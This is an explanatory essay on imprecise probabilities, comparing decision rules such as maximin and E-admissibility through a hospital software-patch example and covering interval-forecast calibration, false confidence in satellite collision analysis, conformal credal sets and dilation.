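If the agent tosses a fair coin of its own to decide whether to bet on heads or tails, it wins with probability 0.5 however biased the other coin is. This mixture beats the die under every distribution, so maximality now excludes the die, and maximin selects the mixture. Troffaes notes that maximality and E-admissibility always agree when the agent can mix its options freely, and also when it has only two options. But the agent has to abide by the result of its toss. Once the toss has selected heads, the agent faces an ordinary bet on heads, and its probability of winning could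 be 0. A maximin agent that reconsidered at that point would switch to the die.

Randomising doesn't help a maximin agent with the patch, because testing alone already has the highest minimum expectation. But under minimax regret, the system would apply the patch with a probability of about one third and test it otherwise. This would lower its largest regret from 3.02 to 2.02, but a hospital might reasonably object to a system that decides at random whether to install untested software.

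The die becomes much more attractive if someone can predict the agent's bet and rig the coin to land the other way. Both coin bets then lose for certain, while the die still wins with probability 0.45. Randomising helps only if the predictor must rig the coin without knowing how the agent's own toss will land. The standard definitions of the decision rules don't cover this case, because they assume, as Troffaes states, that the state of the world doesn't depend on the agent's decision.

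Dalrymple presented the bet as evidence that a single distribution can't represent every reasonable belief. Critics replied that the agent can have a distribution over how the coin might behave, including the possibility that it lands opposite to the bet. Suppose an agent gives rigging a probability of q and otherwise thinks heads and tails equally likely. A coin bet then wins with probability (1 − q) / 2, so an ordinary Bayesian agent should prefer the die whenever q is above 0.1. Dalrymple answered that any such distribution still implies an overall probability of heads, which makes either heads or tails better than the die. But if the agent's choice affects the coin, the agent should use the probability of winning given each bet rather than the overall probability of heads, and a single distribution can supply it.

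The critics therefore have the stronger argument about the predictor. If there is no predictor, the die is not the best choice under any distribution, and an agent that can randomise should reject it. The case for an imprecise belief is stronger when the agent suspects rigging but can't tell whether q is nearer to 0.02 or to 0.5, because its choice then depends on a number it can't determine from its evidence.

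### Elga's two bets

A decision rule that works well for a single choice can give poor results over a series of choices. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses two bets on a proposition H to argue that a perfectly rational agent must have exact probabilities. The agent knows in advance that it will be offered bet A and, immediately afterwards, bet B. It learns nothing about H in between, and it cares only about money.

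| Gain in dollars | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | 15 |
| Bet B | 15 | −10 |
| Both bets | 5 | 5 |

The two bets together guarantee a gain of $5, so an agent that refuses both ends up $5 worse off than if it had accepted both, whether or not H is true. An agent with an exact probability p for H never refuses both. Bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p dollars and bet B has an expected value of 25p − 10 dollars, so the agent refuses A only if p is at least 0.6 and refuses B only if p is at most 0.4.

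When the agent's probability for H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, bet A has an expected value between −$5 and $12.50, and bet B between −$7.50 and $10. An agent that considers each bet on its own may refuse both under E-admissibility and maximality, and must refuse both under maximin. If it refuses both, it gets nothing when it could have had $5 for certain. Missing a certain gain differs from accepting a sure loss. Schervish and colleagues prove that if maximin, maximality or E-admissibility requires an agent to take each of several bets over no bet, those bets can't together lose money in every state.

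Elga looks for a rule that would forbid refusing both bets and finds fault with each candidate. The agent could bet as if its probability were the midpoint of its interval, 0.45, but this gives it exact betting prices, and avoiding those was a main reason for using an interval. Elga later credited the philosopher Sarah Moss with showing that an agent following this midpoint rule may not behave like any agent with exact probabilities. In the patch example, for instance, the midpoints are 0.84 for "works", 0.14 for "no effect" and 0.11 for "harm", which add up to 1.09, so a system that used them as prices would be open to a sure loss.

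Alternatively, the agent's interval could narrow with each choice. Refusing bet A would narrow it to between 0.6 and 0.8, and the agent would then accept bet B. Elga objects that, under this rule, someone who puts on a rain poncho would have to become confident of rain without new evidence about the weather.

The agent could also keep its beliefs and plan to accept B if it refuses A. To test this idea, Elga imagines an agent called Sally, who has refused bet A in one case and was never offered it in another. Bet B offers her the same possible gains and losses in both cases, so Elga sees no reason why rationality should require her to accept it in the first and let her refuse it in the second. He makes the same objection to judging whole sequences of actions instead of single ones.

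The main reply is that Elga had overlooked foresight. As Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, points out, the value of accepting bet A depends on what the agent will do about bet B. A maximin agent can work backwards:

1. If it has accepted A, accepting B guarantees 5, while refusing B leaves it with a lowest expectation of −5. It will accept B.
2. If it has refused A, accepting B has a lowest expectation of −7.5, while refusing B guarantees 0. It will refuse B.
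3. Accepting A therefore leads to 5 and refusing A leads to 0, so it accepts A, and then B.

In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) concedes that his argument does not rule out maximin. He adds that an agent following this rule will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information, which many people find hard to accept.

Foresight helps an agent less under the permissive rules. An agent using E-admissibility may refuse bet B even after accepting bet A. If it expects to refuse B either way, it is in effect choosing between A alone and nothing, and it may refuse A because A is worth −5 when p is 0.8. Chandler proposes a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle. At least one well-known rule for imprecise probabilities satisfies this version, but the most permissive rules still violate it.

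The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele defend the permissive rules, under which an agent may refuse both bets. It also argues that the lack of a good decision rule wouldn't show that imprecise beliefs are mistaken. If an argument like Elga's worked, it would also show that people can always rank any two goods, however different, which seems too strong a conclusion.

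Sally can also avoid the problem by choosing a plan for both bets at the start. "Refuse both" is worse than "accept both" in every state, so all five rules exclude it. Elga would object that Sally has no reason to keep to her plan when she is offered bet B. This is a fair point about a person who cares only about money, but engineers can build a software agent that carries out its plan, and an operator would have good reason to want one. Elga's bets are a good argument against making a series of related choices one at a time, but they don't show that an agent's probabilities must be exact.

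### Caution and its costs

The safety case for maximin is that it guarantees a minimum expected payoff. If the true distribution is in the credal set, the hospital's system can expect at least 3.1 from testing, whereas a system that may take any E-admissible action could apply the patch when doing so has an expected loss of 3. Troffaes describes maximin as the best response in a game against nature, where nature picks the distribution that is worst for the agent. That assumption is too pessimistic for ordinary software faults, but it is more realistic when an attacker is looking for weaknesses in the hospital's network.

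The guaranteed minimum can fail if the credal set leaves out the true probabilities. If the records are misleading, and the patch actually works with probability 0.6 and does harm with probability 0.4, testing is worth 1.6, about half that minimum.

Maximin is too pessimistic when evidence is very weak. With vacuous beliefs, the system would compare only the worst payoffs, which are −50 for applying the patch, −5 for testing it and 0 for waiting. It would therefore wait, even if a successful test were worth 6 million instead of 6. It would also keep waiting, because it would never run the test that could tell it more about the patch.

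This preference for waiting depends on the payoff table, which assigns no loss to waiting. But a hospital that leaves a known weakness unpatched may be attacked. If the table included an attack that made waiting worth −100, waiting would have the lowest worst-case payoff of the three options. Maximin favours inaction only if the model treats inaction as safe, which is a poor assumption for many systems.

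The rules' choices also depend on the bounds of the credal set, some more than others. Suppose the engineers keep their lower bounds of 0.70 for "works" and 0.02 for "harm" but change their upper bound for "harm". Maximin selects testing the patch if that bound is above about 0.067 and applying it untested if the bound is lower. Minimax regret makes the same switch at about 0.133, so with an upper bound of 0.10, maximin would have the system test the patch and minimax regret would have it apply the patch untested. The actual bound of 0.20 is well above both thresholds, so a small error in it wouldn't change either choice. Engineers who worry that their bounds are arbitrary can make this check for any decision.

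The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Williamson's objection to the permissive rules, which is that an agent that can't compare its options will be unable to decide. It replies that being able to represent such options as incomparable is one reason to use imprecise probabilities. Also, an agent that is permitted to take either of two actions can still decide by picking one.

A more serious problem is that the permissive rules may allow too much. With vacuous beliefs, E-admissibility and maximality permit applying, testing and waiting, so they give no guidance. The system could ask a person whenever the rules don't settle the choice. This is sensible when the decision is important and can wait, but the hospital stays exposed in the meantime, and nobody can answer such questions thousands of times a day.

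The system could instead use maximin to choose among the E-admissible actions, as in Levi's security stage. This gives a definite answer for the patch and, unlike plain maximin in the die example, never selects an action that every distribution ranks below some alternative. However, it loses some of maximin's protection. In the coin bet, an agent that could not randomise would have to choose heads or tails, and either might have no chance of winning.

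### Altruistic choice and the far future

Since 2024, the question of how much a rule should permit has also come up in online forums about AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. DiGiovanni (2024) asked for people's main reservations in *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, and one person replied that if maximality is to be useful at all, "basically everything becomes permissible".

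This matters most for people who judge actions by their very long-term effects, about which there is little evidence. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, argues that such people may be clueless about whether their decisions make the long-term future better or worse. *A note against the maximality rule* illustrates this uncertainty with an agent whose probability that a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk ranges from 0.45 to 0.65. If a pause would do as much good by reducing the risk as it would do harm otherwise, the expected benefit of supporting it ranges from −0.10 to 0.30 times that amount, so maximality permits both supporting the pause and doing nothing.

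An Effective Altruism Forum post sharing Elga's paper *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* rejects the conclusion that altruism never justifies preferring one action to another, because that conclusion relies on imprecise probabilities. Clifton's *You probably already like imprecise probabilities* defends them, arguing that most people, on reflection, would find arbitrarily precise beliefs about many real-world questions unreasonable. If so, they already accept some imprecision and only have to decide how much each question calls for.

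Elga's argument helps less here than the forum post suggests. His two bets are a problem because together they guarantee a gain, but nobody can guarantee a gain by both supporting and opposing a pause. Elga also says his conclusion allows different rational people to have different exact probabilities on the same evidence. One altruist could settle on 0.48 and oppose the pause while another settles on 0.60 and supports it. Exact probabilities would give each of them an answer but no reason to think it better than the other's.

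Clifton's question about how much imprecision is reasonable is therefore the important one, but it is hard to answer. If the lower end of the interval were 0.51 instead of 0.45, maximality would require the agent to support the pause, and it is hard to imagine evidence about the far future that could justify choosing one number over the other.

### Robust decision making

In the early 2000s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US policy institute, developed a method called robust decision making for the deep uncertainty that public planners often face. Analysts run a proposed plan through computer models under a very large number of assumptions and look for the conditions under which it fails. They then revise the plan to cope with them and repeat the process. The people responsible consider probabilities late, if at all, when they ask whether the conditions for failure are likely enough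 to worry about.

For the patch, the engineers might call an action a failure if its expected value is below 2. Testing meets this target under every distribution in the credal set. Applying the patch fails if the probability of harm is above 0.10 when the patch works with probability 0.7, or above 0.12 when it works with probability 0.8. The hospital learns what would have to be true for applying the patch to be a mistake, rather than getting a ranking. It can also look for a better plan, such as applying the patch first to a few devices that the wards can spare.

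Someone still has to use judgement to choose the target and the range of assumptions. With a target of 4, applying and testing both fall short under some distributions, though not always the same ones. Under (0.70, 0.28, 0.02), for example, applying is worth 6 and testing only 3.82, while under (0.86, 0, 0.14) applying is worth 1.6 and testing 4.46. The hospital would then have to find a new plan, lower its target or decide which kind of failure it minds more.

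## Calibration of interval forecasts, 1982 to 2026

An agent that chooses by expected utility or maximin relies on its probabilities, or its bounds on them, being roughly right. Calibration is the usual check for single probabilities, but it has limits even there, some of which led researchers to study interval forecasts.

### What a coherent forecaster must believe about itself

Dawid imagines a forecaster who gives a probability of rain for the next day, every day, knowing all the past weather. An examiner tests the forecasts on a selection of days. The examiner may use any rule for picking days, provided it settles whether to include a day before seeing that day's weather. Picking every day with a forecast close to 30 percent gives the usual check, and picking only days that follow rain gives a different one. Let pₖ be the share of rainy days among the first k days picked, and πₖ the average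 forecast for those days. Dawid's theorem is that a coherent forecaster gives probability 1 to

pₖ − πₖ → 0 as k grows,

as long as the examiner goes on picking days for ever.

A coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast expects to be calibrated in the long run. Each day's error, the outcome minus the forecast, has an expectation of zero given everything the forecaster knew at the time, so errors on different days are uncorrelated. Each error has a variance of at most 1/4, so the average of k errors has a variance of at most 1/(4k), which approaches zero as k grows. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that a coherent forecaster who doesn't get this feedback need not expect to be calibrated.

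If an agent's model includes the true process, the theorem implies that its forecasts will be calibrated in fact and not only in its own opinion. The theorem is a problem for an agent whose model is wrong. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature that it thinks the next day's maximum has an even chance of exceeding, and the maximum exceeds it on 80 days out of 100. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, those were 100 independent tosses of a fair coin, and the chance of 80 or more heads is below one in a billion. Raising the next figure to correct for this would mean holding two opinions about the same event on the same information, because that figure already takes account of all 100 results. Dawid concluded that anyone who recalibrates a sequence of forecasts in this way is incoherent.

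Dawid found it hard to accept that a coherent forecaster must give zero probability to being miscalibrated, however strong the evidence, when real forecasters often are. He preferred that forecasters treat their own distribution as they would a statistical program, using it while it works and changing it when the results go against it, even though this breaks the rules of coherence. In a published reply, Joseph Kadane answered that no finite run of results can contradict a claim about an infinite limit, and that a forecaster who has already decided how to respond to every possible history has no reason to change its mind later. Kadane also admitted that no human being could list all those histories. I think bounded agents therefore have no right to be certain of their own calibration, because they haven't considered every history.

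### An adversary who reads the forecast

Dawid doubted that any coherent distribution could be calibrated on every possible sequence of weather, but he left the question open. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proved in one page that none could. In the simplest version of the argument, an adversary makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. It then rains on every day with a forecast of 0.3, for example, so the gap between forecast and frequency is 0.7. Every day with a forecast of 0.5 or more stays dry, so the gap is at least 0.5. The calibration error therefore never falls below 0.5, however long the forecaster has to learn.

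The adversary can defeat any forecaster that follows a fixed rule and announces a single number, because it can work out the number in advance. Unlike rain, people respond to forecasts. If the hospital's system published a daily probability of a cyberattack, an attacker could strike only on days when that probability was low. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* covers this case, in which another agent controls the event and sees the forecast first.

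### Hiding the last digit

In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra let the forecaster randomise. The forecaster assigns probabilities to several possible forecasts and draws one. The adversary may know those probabilities and the whole history, but has to decide on the weather without seeing the draw. The forecaster can then guarantee that its calibration error shrinks towards zero on average, whatever the adversary does. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) states that the guarantee holds if neither side knows the other's move before making its own.

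The forecaster doesn't need to randomise much. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* gives a method that only ever draws between two neighbouring forecasts, so at most the last digit is random. Suppose the permitted forecasts are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and a forecast's record is acceptable if the frequency of rain is within 0.1 of it. It has rained on 5 of the 10 days with a forecast of 0.3, which is too many, and on 3 of the 10 days with a forecast of 0.5, which is too few. No other forecast has an acceptable record either, so the forecaster draws between 0.3 and 0.5. Rain would make the record for 0.3 worse and the record for 0.5 better, and a dry day would do the opposite. Since the adversary can't tell which record the day will go into, the harm and the benefit roughly cancel over time.

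### The power of two choices

In 2022 two statisticians found that a forecaster can do better by announcing both neighbours. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, change the game as follows:

1. The forecaster announces an interval no wider than 2ε, where ε is a small number fixed in advance.
2. The adversary sees the interval and decides whether it rains.
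3. If it rains, the day counts as a forecast of the upper end. If it stays dry, the day counts as a forecast of the lower end.

With the permitted forecasts above, ε is 0.1. Instead of drawing between 0.3 and 0.5, the forecaster says "0.3 to 0.5", and both possible outcomes improve its record:

| | Rainy days at 0.3 | Rainy days at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| After rain | 5 of 10 | 4 of 11 |
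| After a dry day | 5 of 11 | 3 of 10 |

The adversary has no harmful move left, so the forecaster doesn't need to randomise. If one of the permitted forecasts has an acceptable record, the forecaster announces that number. Otherwise, it can always find a suitable pair of adjacent forecasts. The frequency of rain can't be too low for the lowest forecast or too high for the highest, so some forecast with too much rain must be next to a higher one with too little.

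Gupta and Ramdas take the gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days the forecaster used it. To get the error, they weight each gap by how often the forecaster used that forecast, add up the weighted gaps, and subtract an allowance of ε. With m permitted forecasts, the interval forecaster's error after T days is at most m/T. For the five forecasts above, this bound is 0.005 after 1,000 days.

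| Forecaster | Worst-case error after T days | Extra days needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Single number, no randomising | does not shrink | no number is enough |
| Single number, randomised | proportional to 1/√T | 100 times as many |
| Narrow interval, no randomising | proportional to 1/T | 10 times as many |

They also prove that no randomised forecaster can beat the 1/√T rate in the worst case. They leave open whether a forecaster with three or more choices could improve on 1/T.

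Part of this gain comes from lenient scoring, because the outcome decides which end of the interval is scored. Without the limit on width, a forecaster could say "0 to 1" every day and have no error. The intervals also have little to do with how much the forecaster knows, since their maximum width is fixed in advance and a forecaster with excellent evidence follows the same procedure as one with none. Foster and Hart (2023) observe that if anyone can guarantee calibration without knowing about the weather, calibration is doubtful as a test of expertise. The calibration guarantee is useful for a system whose forecasts an opponent can read, but it doesn't show that the system's intervals reflect its evidence.

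### Counting events between two totals

A more direct definition suits intervals that do express limited evidence. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, starts from the idea that forecasts should predict how many events of a given set will happen. Single-number forecasts are calibrated on a set if they add up to the number of events that occur. Interval forecasts, with lower ends lᵢ and upper ends uᵢ, are imprecisely calibrated if the number of events lies between the two totals:

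Σ lᵢ ≤ Σ yᵢ ≤ Σ uᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 if event i happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a forecaster gives ten events a probability of 0.2 to 0.4 each, and three of them happen. The lower ends add up to 2 and the upper ends to 4, and three lies between these totals, so the forecasts pass the calibration test. They would fail if only one event happened, or if five did. A forecaster who said "0 to 1" ten times would have totals of 0 and 10. Höltgen points out that this vacuous forecast is always imprecisely calibrated, so rewarding calibration alone rewards uninformative forecasts. A scoring rule must also penalize wide intervals. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014), an earlier study of rules for updating sets of probabilities, also found the obvious extension of calibration very weak and introduced a stricter version, "sharp" calibration.

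Chance makes the test unreliable on small sets. If each of the ten events independently has a probability of 0.3, in the middle of the interval, the number that happen falls outside the range from 2 to 4 about 30 percent of the time. With 100 such events, the forecasts fail the test only about 2 percent of the time. But if the true probability is 0.4, at the edge of the interval, they still fail in almost half of all sets of 100. A fair examiner should therefore allow a margin for chance. Höltgen similarly suggests that an examiner could widen single-number forecasts by a margin that shrinks as the number of forecasts grows.

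The choice of set matters too, because a total doesn't show where in the set the events fell. All three might have been among the last three forecasts. Höltgen recommends checking calibration on sets of events that matter equally to the agent, because the totals then predict how well the agent will do. Suppose each of the ten events is a harmful patch that costs the hospital 50, and a harmless patch costs nothing. Imprecise calibration guarantees a total loss between 100 and 200, and three harmful patches cost 150. An agent that plans for its worst expectation therefore won't lose more than it planned for over the whole set. For harmful events like these, the upper forecasts give the worst total. Höltgen's printed formula always uses the lower forecasts, which is correct only if the agent wants the events to happen.

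### Good decisions and honest widths

For single-number forecasts, the aims of a good proper score and good calibration are aligned. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, generalise both ideas to sets of probabilities and argue that they serve different goals, which can diverge when forecasts are imprecise. They define both ideas relative to a decision problem and a model of the data. The paper also connects both ideas to group distributional robustness, a way of training machine-learning models to perform well on the group of cases they handle worst.

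Beliefs that lead to the same score can differ in calibration. Suppose an agent believes that the probability of rain is between 0.2 and 0.4 and has to report one number r under the Brier score. For any r below 0.5, the penalty is larger if it rains than if it stays dry, so the expected penalty is highest when the true probability is 0.4. A maximin agent therefore reports 0.4 and expects a penalty of at most 0.24. An agent with the exact belief 0.4 would report the same number, and so would one with the interval from 0 to 0.4. All three always receive the same penalty, but if it rains on three days out of ten, the exact belief is miscalibrated and the two intervals are not.

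Here p(1 − p), the smallest expected penalty an agent could achieve if it knew p, determines the report. Fröhlich and Williamson call the general version decision-theoretic entropy and find that it plays a key role in both goals. A score based on an agent's decisions can thus reward it for acting well without revealing whether its intervals are too wide. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) reports a similar result, and designing rewards for honest intervals is a separate problem.

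### False confidence

Statisticians face a related problem when they infer a fixed but unknown quantity from data. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) approaches this problem through the risk of collisions in orbit, where analysts had noticed that worse tracking data can make a collision look less likely.

Suppose two satellites collide if they pass within 10 metres of each other, and the error in their estimated relative position is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1,000 metres in each of two directions. A Bayesian who starts by treating all positions as equally likely gets a distribution centred on the estimate. Even if the estimate puts the satellites at the same point, the probability of a collision is only 1 − exp(−10² / (2 × 1,000²)), or about 0.00005. The Bayesian is therefore at least 99.99 percent sure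 of a miss whatever the data show, even when the satellites are about to collide. With a standard deviation of 10 metres, the same estimate would give a probability of 0.39.

The false confidence theorem generalises this example. It applies to any method that uses data to produce a probability distribution with a density for an unknown quantity. The false confidence rate of a hypothesis H is the largest chance, over all values of the quantity that make H false, that the method gives H a probability above 1 − α. For any α and τ between 0 and 1, some hypothesis has a false confidence rate above τ. With α = 0.05 and τ = 0.99, for instance, some hypothesis gets a probability above 95 percent in over 99 percent of data sets for a value of the quantity that makes it false.

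Martin (2025) argues in *Possibilistic inferential models* that the problem is additivity. Because the probabilities of a collision and a miss must add up to 1, a lack of evidence for a collision automatically becomes confidence in a miss. Lower probabilities don't have this defect, since the lower probabilities of a collision and a miss can both be low. Martin (2026) concludes in his lecture slides, *Statistics, imprecise probabilities, and possibilistic inferential models*, that imprecision is "an obligation" rather than an option.

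His own method scores each possible value of the unknown quantity by the chance of seeing data that fit the value no better than the actual data do. The upper probability of a hypothesis is the highest score among the values that make it true. If the estimated miss distance is 1,000 metres, with a standard deviation of 1,000 metres, the nearest position that would mean a collision is 990 metres from the estimate. An error at least that large has a probability of exp(−990² / (2 × 1,000²)), or about 0.61. The probability of a collision is therefore between 0 and 0.61, whereas the Bayesian figure is about 0.00003. If the standard deviation falls to 200 metres with the same estimate, the upper probability drops to about 0.000005, so better data can rule out a collision.

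Martin proves that this method gives a false hypothesis a lower probability above 0.95 in at most 5 percent of data sets, whatever the truth is. The vacuous answer, "between 0 and 1", satisfies the same guarantee, so he also asks that the bounds be as informative as possible.

### Objections to Martin's claim

A commenter on the LessWrong post *the false confidence theorem and bayesian reasoning* argues that the theorem is unsurprising. Before a shot, anyone would be almost certain that the bullet will miss any given tiny circle, but someone can always draw such a circle around the hole afterwards. The commenter adds that satellite collisions are rare, so a low probability is right when little is known about a particular pair of satellites.

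Martin replies that false confidence also affects ordinary hypotheses. He simulated 1,000 data sets, each with 25 points around a line that crosses zero at −3, and used a standard Bayesian method to assess the false hypothesis that the line crosses zero above −1. The false confidence rate was very high at every level of α. He suspects that false confidence arises from hypotheses about non-linear functions of the unknowns, such as this crossing point, which is a ratio, or the distance between two satellites.

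The example answers the charge of triviality, but the commenter's point about rarity still matters. If the Bayesian's starting distribution matches how satellites really pass one another, about 3 in 100,000 of the pairs with a forecast of 0.00003 will collide, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated. Martin's guarantee covers the few pairs on a collision course, but an operator relying on it would also move satellites that were not going to collide. With errors of 1,000 metres, moving a satellite whenever the upper probability of a collision exceeded 0.05 would mean moving it for every estimated miss of less than about 2.5 kilometres. An operator with reliable records of past encounters should use them. Martin assumes that no such prior information exists, a situation he concedes is rare in practice.

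Statisticians who share Martin's concern for error rates raise a different objection. *Confidence in confidence distributions!* (Cunen, Hjort and Schweder, 2020) shows that a confidence distribution avoids false confidence in a simplified satellite problem. Such a distribution spreads confidence over the values of an unknown so that its intervals cover the truth at the stated rates. In the example above, a confidence distribution for the miss distance alone would give a collision about 0.61, the same value as Martin's upper probability. *Space Oddity?* similarly finds that the usual estimate of collision probability can be badly biased, although accurate inference about the miss distance is possible. A single precise distribution can therefore be reliable for a question chosen in advance. Martin's case is stronger for an agent that wants to answer any question about the unknowns from one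 state of belief.

### Calibrated credal sets for small models

Engineers can also use data to decide how wide a credal set should be. Huang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Calibration via Conformalized Credal Inference*, do this for small models that run on devices with little memory or power. Their method is conformal, meaning that it sets the margin around a new prediction by looking at the errors of earlier ones. It has three steps:

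1. Before deployment, run the small model and a larger, more accurate one on the same unlabelled inputs, and measure how far apart their probability distributions are on each input.
2. Choose a radius that covers most of these distances. With 99 inputs and a target of 90 percent, it is the 90th smallest distance.
3. After deployment, run only the small model, and take as the credal set every distribution within that radius of its output.

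If the new input comes from the same source as the earlier ones, its distance is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. There is therefore at least a 90 percent chance that the distance is among the 90 smallest and that the credal set contains the large model's distribution.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on photographs of aeroplanes, cars and birds, using a large model with 95.58 percent accuracy and small models with 70 to 90 percent accuracy. They also tested it on pairs of sentences, where the models judged whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Coverage stayed close to the 90 percent target, and more accurate small models produced smaller sets. A device could decline to answer when its set is too large.

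When a device needs a single distribution, the method goes the same fraction of the way from the lower to the upper bound for every outcome, choosing the fraction that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the hospital's patch, that fraction is about 0.38, which gives 0.806 for "works", 0.106 for "no effect" and 0.088 for "harm". Testing is then worth 4.29 and applying 3.65. In the experiments, the single distributions had an expected calibration error about 4 percent lower than the small model's on the photographs and about 5 percent lower on the sentences. Their error was also about 3 and 2 percent lower, respectively, than that of the Laplace approximation, a Bayesian method that takes little compute. With suitable settings, the small models lost no accuracy.

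These gains show that the sets help produce better single probabilities, but they aren't a test of decisions made with the sets themselves. The coverage guarantee applies to the large model's distribution, not the true frequencies, so if the large model is overconfident about a kind of patch, the small model's credal sets will tend to reproduce the mistake. The 90 percent coverage is an average over all inputs, so the sets could miss much more often on unfamiliar patches if they miss less often on routine ones. The guarantee no longer holds if the hospital starts to receive patches unlike those used to set the radius.

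## Learning from evidence with a set of probabilities, 1993 to 2025

Engineers can choose an agent's initial credal set, but the agent has to revise it as evidence arrives. The standard rule is to discard any distribution that gave the evidence a probability of 0 and condition the rest on the evidence.

Suppose an inspection of the code rules out "no effect" for the hospital's patch. A distribution that gave probability w to "works" and h to "harm" now gives w / (w + h) to "works". Across the credal set, this probability ranges from about 0.78 (0.70 / 0.90) to 0.98. Applying the patch is worth between −3.33 and 8.8, and testing it is worth between 3.56 and 5.78, so testing is still the maximin choice.

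The generalised Bayes rule is the counterpart for lower previsions. The lower prevision of f given an event B is the number μ for which

L(I_B × (f − μ)) = 0,

where I_B is 1 if B happens and 0 if it doesn't. In betting terms, μ is the highest price the agent will pay for f in a trade that lapses if B doesn't happen. For applying the patch, μ is −3.33. The gamble f − μ then pays 13.33 if the patch works and −46.67 if it does harm, and its lowest expectation is 0.70 × 13.33 − 0.20 × 46.67 = 0. The two rules agree whenever the lower probability of B is above 0. If it is 0, the equation may have several solutions, but the agent can still condition the distributions that give B some probability. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* identifies this procedure with what Walley called the regular extension.

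The inspection widened the range of values for applying the patch from 11.8 to 12.1 units wide. The opposite finding, that the patch has no effect, would have fixed the value at exactly 0. In some cases, though, every possible finding makes an agent's beliefs less precise.

### Dilation

Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, investigated when this happens. The standard example uses a fair coin and an unrelated event A, whose probability a could be anything from 0 to 1. The agent will learn whether "heads" and A agree, meaning that both are true or both are false. Since the coin and A are independent,

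P(heads and agree) = 0.5a

P(agree) = 0.5a + 0.5(1 − a) = 0.5

P(heads given agree) = 0.5a / 0.5 = a.

If the agent learns that they agree, its probability for heads goes from exactly 0.5 to the whole interval from 0 to 1. If it learns that they disagree, its probability for heads is 1 − a, which also ranges from 0 to 1. The agent therefore knows in advance that its belief about the coin will become vacuous, whichever it learns.

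Critics see this as a defect because free evidence seems to destroy knowledge. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that dilation conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a decision. Suppose a maximin agent is offered a ticket that pays 1 on heads, at a price of 0.40. If it decides before learning anything, it buys the ticket and expects to gain 0.10. If it first learns whether heads and A agree, its lowest expected gain from buying is −0.40, so it declines. An agent that foresees this would pay up to 0.10 to avoid the information.

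The example is less strange if A means that a sensor is working. The sensor reports the coin correctly if A is true and reports the opposite if A is false, so "heads and A agree" means that the sensor reports heads. After that report, the coin is heads exactly when the sensor is working, and the agent has no idea how likely that is. The agent's original probability of heads was exactly 0.5 only because the unknown reliability cancels out when the agent averages over both possible reports. The coin is independent of A, but it is independent of the report only if a is 0.5.

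Dilation can also be reasonable. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* discusses the philosopher James Joyce's example of an urn in which every coin with a chance α of landing heads has a partner with a chance of 1 − α. Someone draws a coin and tosses it twice. The probability that the first toss lands heads is exactly 0.5. If it does, the probability that the second also lands heads is between 0.5, if all the coins are fair, and 1, if they all have two heads or two tails. If the first toss lands tails, the range is from 0 to 0.5. Either result widens the agent's range of probabilities for the second toss, because the agent learns which way the coin is more likely to lean but not how strongly.

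Using another rule doesn't necessarily prevent dilation. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) compares the generalised Bayes rule with Dempster's rule, which divides the upper probability of "A and B" by that of B, and the Geometric rule, which does the same with lower probabilities. In the sensor example, every distribution gives the report a probability of 0.5, so all three rules produce the interval from 0 to 1. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that dilation persists in some models even as data accumulate without limit.

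Coussement, De Cooman and De Vos (2025), in *Conditioning Accept-Desirability Models in the Context of AGM-like Belief Change*, add an argument from logic. In the standard theory of belief revision, someone who learns a fact consistent with their beliefs should add it and keep everything they believed before. Coussement and colleagues prove that conditioning satisfies this axiom for classical logic and for exact probabilities, but not for sets of probabilities in general. In their counterexample, an agent accepts a gamble that loses 1 in states 1 and 3 and gains 1 in states 2 and 4. If it learns that the state is 1 or 2, or learns instead that the state is 3 or 4, its beliefs become vacuous and it no longer accepts the gamble.

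Withdrawing from the gamble is sensible, since the agent may have accepted a loss in state 1 only because of a likely gain in state 4, which the evidence has now excluded. So the axiom seems too strong for beliefs about gambles, and dilation can correctly describe what the agent knows. Whether the agent should act on the wider set is a separate question.

### A plan the agent abandons

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2008) shows that a maximin agent can make a plan and then reject it whatever it later learns. The paper's abstract example could describe a patch that works with probability 2/3 and a status light that is either red or green. The agent doesn't know how the light is related to the patch. It will see the light and then predict whether the patch works, with a penalty of 1 if it is wrong.

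| Way of predicting | Worst expected penalty before seeing the light | Worst expected penalty after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Always say "works" | 1/3 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 |

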